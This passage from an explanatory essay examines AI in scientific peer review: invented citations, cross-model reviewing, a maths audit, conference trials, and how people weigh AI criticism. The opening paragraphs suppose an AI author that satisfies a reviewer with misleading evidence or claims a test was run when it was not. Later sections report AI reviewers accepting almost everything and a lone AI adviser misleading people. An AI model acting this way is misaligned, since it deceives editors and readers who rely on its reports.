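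In the pollution study, the AI reviewer might complain that the accuracy figure has no margin of error. The author system could repeat the random split 20 times and report that the accuracy hardly varies. This would answer the complaint truthfully but show only that the result hardly depends on which random split is used. The paper would look more rigorous, but the model would still do worse in a new region.

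If the reviewer objected to the split, the author system should hold out whole blocks of the map and report the lower accuracy. But a system that can satisfy the reviewer with words alone might write that the result held up without running the new test. To catch this, the editor would need the code and results as well as the revised text.

### References that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent references, and these can survive peer review. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examines 100 invented references in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero, which sells AI-text detection tools, had found them by scanning 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and having people check what its software flagged. The invented references appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of the total. Three to five experts had reviewed each of these papers.

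Two-thirds of the references were entirely made up. Another 27% mixed real and false details, such as real authors with a title they never wrote. Some were easy to spot, including one to "John Smith and Jane Doe" and one to "Firstname Lastname". The reviewers probably never looked closely at the reference lists, so these cases are better evidence of what reviewers check than of what they can recognise.

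One invented reference had also appeared in an early version of another paper, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the false reference from that paper and repeated it. If so, an AI reviewer trained on the same text might recognise the reference and accept it as real. A human author could also have copied it directly, so this is only a possible example of a shared false belief.

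Invented references appear to be getting more common. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

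The rate was apparently much higher at Agents4Science. An automated search found a match for every reference in only about 44% of submissions. However, a reference without a match isn't necessarily invented. In *Testing Our Foundations*, the researchers started with 464 suspicious references and, after conservative checks by hand, classed only 30 as invented.

Specialists have some chance of noticing an invented reference in their own field, because they know the main papers and researchers. In the pollution paper, an invented study of satellite readings would look normal to reviewers from machine learning and public health. A reviewer who searched for every reference would catch it without knowing any atmospheric science.

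### Would a different model catch more?

An editor might try to avoid shared beliefs by choosing a reviewer model from a different company than the author model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of software material written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed the material in new sessions, without access to the conversation that had produced it.

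In the main comparison, one Claude review of each item found 56 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two Claude reviews found 64, or 42.7%. Pairing Claude with GPT-5.4 found about a third more errors with the same number of reviews.

But GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 items that allowed the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors, and a mixed pair found 82. That difference is too small to rule out chance, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more capable one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, came from a different company than Claude but did no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

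The two models' misses weren't independent either. If they had been, the mixed pair would have found about 64% of the errors instead of 56.7%. This fits the earlier evidence that models from different companies tend to miss the same things.

The scoring may also have put Claude at a disadvantage. A program matched each criticism to the planted errors partly by comparing keywords. The material and the answer key were in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, while the other models' reviews were mostly in Korean. Song acknowledges this, and also that the main comparison was one of the more favourable ones available. Across other pairings of the same reviews, mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30.0–42.7%.

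The study has a single author and includes no research papers. It also doesn't really test for shared false beliefs, because Claude planted the errors on instruction and could recognise them as wrong. An AI author that mistakenly uses a random split treats the split as sound. A better test would collect mistakes that a model made unintentionally, have specialists confirm them, and compare how often that model and others catch them.

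A different model can also raise false alarms because of gaps in its own knowledge. Song traced 187 of the 1,995 false positives from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models to such gaps. Most of these were claims that a feature or tool mentioned in the material didn't exist.

### Fewer errors, or fewer that AI can see?

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes an audit of mathematics papers on arXiv. He and four colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol pick out each paper's main theorems and look for counterexamples, specific cases where a theorem fails. They then had each counterexample verified and sorted by how much damage it did.

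| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major error (a central claim needs reworking) | 5.95% | 1.46% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Meaning clear, but the theorem fails as worded | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |

The fall in major errors is based on small numbers, since only 39 papers in the earlier period and 2 in the later one had a major error. At the earlier rate, about eight of the 137 recent papers would have had one, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be about 1%. The rise in papers with no counterexample involves many more papers, so the overall change is unlikely to be due to chance.

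Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already checked their papers with AI and fixed what it found. He adds that AI may have helped write more of the recent papers, and that errors in an AI-generated argument may be harder for a model to find. More than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use in those two months.

If authors did check their papers with AI first, the papers improved, but probably by less than the audit suggests. Suppose that 10% of papers originally had a major error, and that AI could detect the error in 6% of all papers. Authors run a similar model and fix three-quarters of the detectable errors. The audit's figure then falls by 75%, from 6% to 1.5%, much as it did here, while the true figure falls by only 45%, from 10% to 5.5%.

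Human specialists could help settle the question by checking a random sample of papers from each period, including papers in which the AI found nothing. If they also found far fewer errors in the recent papers, the papers really are better. If they found about as many as before, the errors have become harder for AI to detect. Computer-checked proofs could provide the same check for some theorems.

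It would also help to separate papers whose authors used AI only to check their work from papers in which AI wrote some of the proofs. In the first group, better checking should reduce the errors found by both specialists and AI. If AI found few errors in the second group but specialists found many, that would suggest that the AI reviewer shares a blind spot with the AI that wrote the proofs. Repeating the audit with another company's model would be cheaper than hiring specialists, but if both models found the same fall in errors, they might share the same blind spot.

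Mathematics is unusually easy to audit this way because a mathematician can confirm a counterexample no matter who found it. A similar fall in AI-reported errors would be much harder to interpret in papers that span several fields, because no single specialist could check for everything the AI might have missed.

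## Which combinations of people, models and mechanical checks catch more?

Three large conferences have tested AI in live peer review, but none measured whether reviewers caught more errors. Experiments outside peer review are more relevant to work that spans fields, because participants judged claims they knew little about. AI helped them when it showed them evidence, but often misled them when it argued for a wrong answer. Editors therefore have good reason to prefer checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as running the authors' code.

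### AI feedback on human reviews

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 of a system that used five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 to comment on human reviews. Two copies read the paper and the review and drafted comments, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed wrong or petty comments, and a fifth formatted the rest. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Its designers did not want it to suggest new criticisms.

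The team randomly assigned papers to have none, half or all of their reviews selected for feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared old and new versions of 100 revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. However, all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so 89% is a best-case figure.

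The trial did not count errors in papers, but the feedback may have removed a few mistaken criticisms. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. Such corrections were rare because the system had to quote a passage that proved the reviewer wrong. The system would not have helped with the random split in the invented pollution paper unless a reviewer had already raised the subject.

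### An AI review for every paper

The AAAI-26 conference gave all 22,977 papers in its full review phase a clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. It made five passes through each paper, looking for problems with its overall argument, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance. It could run Python code while checking evaluation and correctness, and search the web while judging significance. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

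The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, which was probably wise. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that four of six OpenAI models accepted nearly all of 137 papers submitted to a conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter. GPT-5, the model behind the AAAI system, accepted about two-thirds.

A voluntary survey drew 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones at identifying technical errors, and 0.61 higher at raising points they had not considered. They also thought AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found a problem a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said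 the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Nobody checked how many of the reported errors were real.

In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 63.9% of them, and the same model with a single prompt found 42.9%. The biggest gain was on errors in a paper's overall argument, where the detection rate rose from 35% to 67%. The test doesn't show whether the improvement came from the tools, the division into passes or just the extra computing.

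The final review also left out some errors the system had found. The pass devoted to significance caught 82 of the 154 errors of that type, but the final review mentioned only 69, so at least 13 were lost. An editor could recover such errors by reading the notes from each pass. The system's self-criticism is a weaker safeguard. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which an AI reviewed its own critique and found nothing wrong with it.

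### Two rules for reviewers

ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, tested two policies on reviewers' use of language models, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared them. One policy banned language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

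Authors had agreed to either policy for 16,877 papers, and the organisers moved a random tenth of these to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer, and the committee members who oversaw them rated them very slightly higher. This difference in rated quality disappeared in a second comparison, in which reviewers randomly assigned to different policies assessed the same 940 papers.

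Many reviewers broke the rules, so the trial compared some AI use with somewhat more AI use. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported a use that it prohibited. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, a detector classed 48% of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the looser policy.

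Kim, Deng and colleagues did not measure whether reviews were accurate, and they suggest that future studies should. Two-thirds of the reviewers who used a model said it helped them understand the paper. That could be valuable when part of a paper is outside the reviewer's field, but the researchers did not analyze such papers separately in their trial.

ICML also offered authors feedback from a Gemini-based system before they submitted, and reports that the feedback enabled them to fix gaps in their theory and run new experiments. When authors revise to satisfy an AI reviewer, the errors that remain may be the ones that AI can't detect.

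### Can people judge a criticism from outside their field?

If an AI reviewer tells the editor of the pollution paper that satellite readings don't show what the air is like at street level, the editor has to decide whether to believe it. *Position on LLM-Assisted Peer Review* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should coach reviewers, but acknowledges that junior reviewers might accept its suggestions uncritically. Senior scientists may be no better able to judge suggestions about a field they don't know.

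In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of AI assistance people can use. They asked members of the public to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of its work. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right 60.5% of the time.

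People who saw only the fact-checker's search results and quotations did better than unaided people when it was right (79.3% correct, compared with 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5%). People who also saw its reasoning and verdict got about 85% right when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, which roughly cancelled out the gain. For the pollution paper, this suggests that an AI reviewer should show the editor the passage where Reid and colleagues explain why they added weather data, and leave out its own verdict.

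Once the participants had more practice, quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence score made them less accurate than people working alone.

Explanations worked much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanation got 72.5% right. The explanation also helped people reject wrong answers, raising the rejection rate from 27.5% to 47.5%.

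The difference may be that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the explanation, while a factual claim usually doesn't. A criticism of the random split falls between the two, because anyone can follow the argument about copying the square next door, but an outsider can't tell from that argument whether neighbouring squares are alike.

### One adviser or two?

An AI reviewer that argues for its criticism resembles the single adviser in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The study had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 after questioning either one AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time, or two advisers on opposite sides. Debate between two advisers raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with one adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

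The single adviser was persuasive whether or not it was right. Of the people who began with the wrong answer, 74.7% changed their minds when the adviser argued for the right one, while 50.7% of those who began with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it.

Suppose an editor who assumes that papers are sound responds to AI criticism in the same way. In the earlier example, an AI reviewer flagged 24 papers, of which 6 had a serious error. The editor would accept about 4.5 of the 6 correct alarms and 9 of the 18 false ones. A third of the accepted alarms would be correct, only slightly better than the quarter that would be correct if the editor accepted them all. The real figure could be higher or lower, since editors are used to weighing criticism and people have unusually strong beliefs about COVID-19.

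A debate might help the editor more. One model could argue that the random split inflates the accuracy, and another could defend the split. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many mistakes in earlier experiments with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opposing model has a reason to bring up that evidence.

However, the evidence for debate is mixed. A one-round debate didn't improve accuracy in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 non-experts on ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant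 difference. The improvement is real, but because the group was small, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing.

Combining several people's answers after a debate, giving more weight to confident answers, brought accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate first did not improve accuracy further. When weaker AI models acted as judges, debate helped some but not others, and larger panels of these models were no more accurate than smaller ones. Similarly, none of the six remedies that Wei and colleagues tried on AI review panels fully worked.

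Specialists can miss an AI's mistakes too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They seldom changed their own ratings, even when they noticed the AI was wrong.

None of these experiments used criticisms of research papers, so they can't say how often an editor or reviewer would be misled by one.

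### Checks that don't depend on opinion

Some criticisms need very little judgement, such as pointing out that a number in a table doesn't match the text. James Zou, a computer scientist who worked on the ICLR trial and helped organise Agents4Science, thinks AI reviewers are strongest on these "objective, checkable inconsistencies", according to Stanford's *Exploring AI’s growing role in scientific peer review*.

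Simple programs have done checks of this kind for years. One of them, GRIM, tests whether a reported average is possible. If 25 people each give a whole-number rating, their average must be a multiple of 0.04, so it can be 3.44 or 3.48 but not 3.47. A reader can confirm that an average is impossible with a calculator, without knowing the field. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues report in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* that GRIM found impossible averages in about half of the psychology articles tested.

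Mechanical checks differ in what they can settle:

| Check | What it can settle | What it would miss in the pollution paper |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing numbers | Whether the reported figures are possible and consistent | The random split, because its figures are consistent |
| Running the authors' code | Whether the code produces the reported accuracy | The random split, because the code would reproduce the inflated accuracy |
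| Reading the cited sources | Whether they support what the authors say | Relevant work that the authors didn't cite |
| Formal proof | Whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions | Whether those assumptions hold for this map |

Each check can work well within its limits. For example, requiring Skepthical to read cited papers seems to have helped it catch misquoted sources. But none of the four checks would catch the random split, because someone first has to suspect that the split is a problem.

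Once someone questions how the data were split for training and testing, the authors' code becomes much more useful. An editor who can't judge the criticism can ask the authors, or an AI agent with access to the code and data, to hold out whole blocks of the map and run the model again. If the accuracy drops sharply, as it did when Ploton and colleagues tried this with forest maps, the editor can see, without knowing any atmospheric science, that the result depends heavily on the split.

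AI reviewers could therefore be asked to attach a test to each serious criticism and predict the result. No study described here has tried this, and it wouldn't suit every paper. A new calculation can't show whether a bacterium has arsenic in its DNA, and specialists still disagree about the right split for some maps.

### What a formal proof settles

A formal proof is the strictest of these checks. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

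The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger grids follow a similar pattern, with many more products. A well-known shortcut computes the determinant in a number of steps roughly proportional to the cube of the grid's width. According to the theorem, the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that no method built from additions and multiplications can keep the number of steps below a fixed power of the width.

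In Lean, every step of a proof must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. A small core program checks each step and rejects any that breaks the rules, however plausible it looks. This removes the worry that an AI reviewer might share a false belief with the AI that wrote the proof. Readers don't have to trust the company behind either AI or follow the argument themselves, but they still have to read the definitions and the final statement, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Complexity theorists can do that far more quickly than they could check the whole proof.

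An applied paper has a further gap, between the formal statement and the world. Suppose the pollution researchers include a Lean proof of a standard statistical result, which assumes that the 1,000 test squares are an independent random sample of the places where the model will be used. Under that assumption, the share of squares the model predicts well in the test will differ from the true share by more than 4.3 percentage points at most 5% of the time, because 2e^(−2 × 1,000 × 0.043²) is just under 0.05.

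The proof is correct, but it doesn't support the paper's claim. The researchers want to use the model in other regions, but all the test squares come from this one. Lean can't detect the problem, because in the proof "the places where the model will be used" is only a label for a mathematical object. Checking whether the label fits these squares requires information about the study.

Still, unlike an ordinary paper, the formal version states the assumption explicitly, so a reader is much more likely to ask whether it is true.

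### Sending each assumption to a specialist

An editor could get much of that advantage without a formal proof by asking a model to list what a paper assumes from each field, with a quotation for each assumption. The editor would then tell the model each reviewer's expertise and ask which assumptions none of the reviewers can check. This would show which specialist is missing, even if the editor doesn't know the field well enough to notice.

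For the pollution paper, the list might include the assumption that satellite readings reflect the air people breathe. Neither of the paper's reviewers works on the atmosphere, so the editor would send that item to an atmospheric scientist. Another item would be the assumption that accuracy on the test squares predicts accuracy in a new region. This is a combined-knowledge claim, so the editor would need to ask two questions in order:

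1. The atmospheric scientist: how similar is the air in neighbouring squares?
2. The machine-learning specialist: if neighbouring squares are nearly alike, what does a random split show about a new region?

The second question contains the answer to the first, so neither specialist has to guess what the other knows. Answering each question should also take much less time than a full review, which might make specialists more willing to help.

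Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest something similar, with a separate model reviewing the paper from the perspective of each discipline, but they don't test it. The evidence for each step of the procedure described here is thin:

| Step | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| A model lists the assumptions from each field | Not in any study described here |
| The model identifies the missing expertise | Not in any study described here |
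| The editor finds a specialist | Partly. AI cut the time needed to identify reviewers by 73% in one study cited by Porsdam Mann and colleagues, but not specifically for missing fields |
| The specialist answers a narrow question | Not in peer review. The experts in *EduPanel* did a related task and missed more than half of the errors |
| The editor passes answers between specialists | Only in puzzles, where a fixed procedure for sharing facts helped teams of AI models |

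An editor might try to save time by sending out only the assumptions the model doubts. Jain and colleagues found that this kind of sorting works for fact-checking. Their AI fact-checker alone correctly judged 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged the sentences it was least sure of, and to 91.3% when those people also saw its quotations.

But sorting by confidence works only if the model is unsure when it is likely to be wrong. A model that has read hundreds of papers with random splits may be confident that the split is fine. For papers that span fields, it seems safer to send out every assumption that the main result depends on, however confident the model is.

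Listing the assumptions is probably the weakest step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model lists 80% of the faulty assumptions, the editor finds each specialist needed 90% of the time, and each specialist answers correctly 95% of the time. The procedure would catch 68% of the errors that need one specialist (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95) and 58% of those that need two (0.8 × 0.9² × 0.95²). If the model listed only 40% of the faulty assumptions, both figures would halve, and the editor would have no way of knowing which assumptions were missing.

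Researchers could test this step with fairly few resources, starting with the flawed papers listed in the surveys of data leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan collected. A model could list the assumptions in each paper without being told about the fault, and specialists could check whether the list includes the faulty one. Some of these papers may be in the model's training data along with criticism of them, so the test should also include recent papers whose faults nobody has yet described in print.
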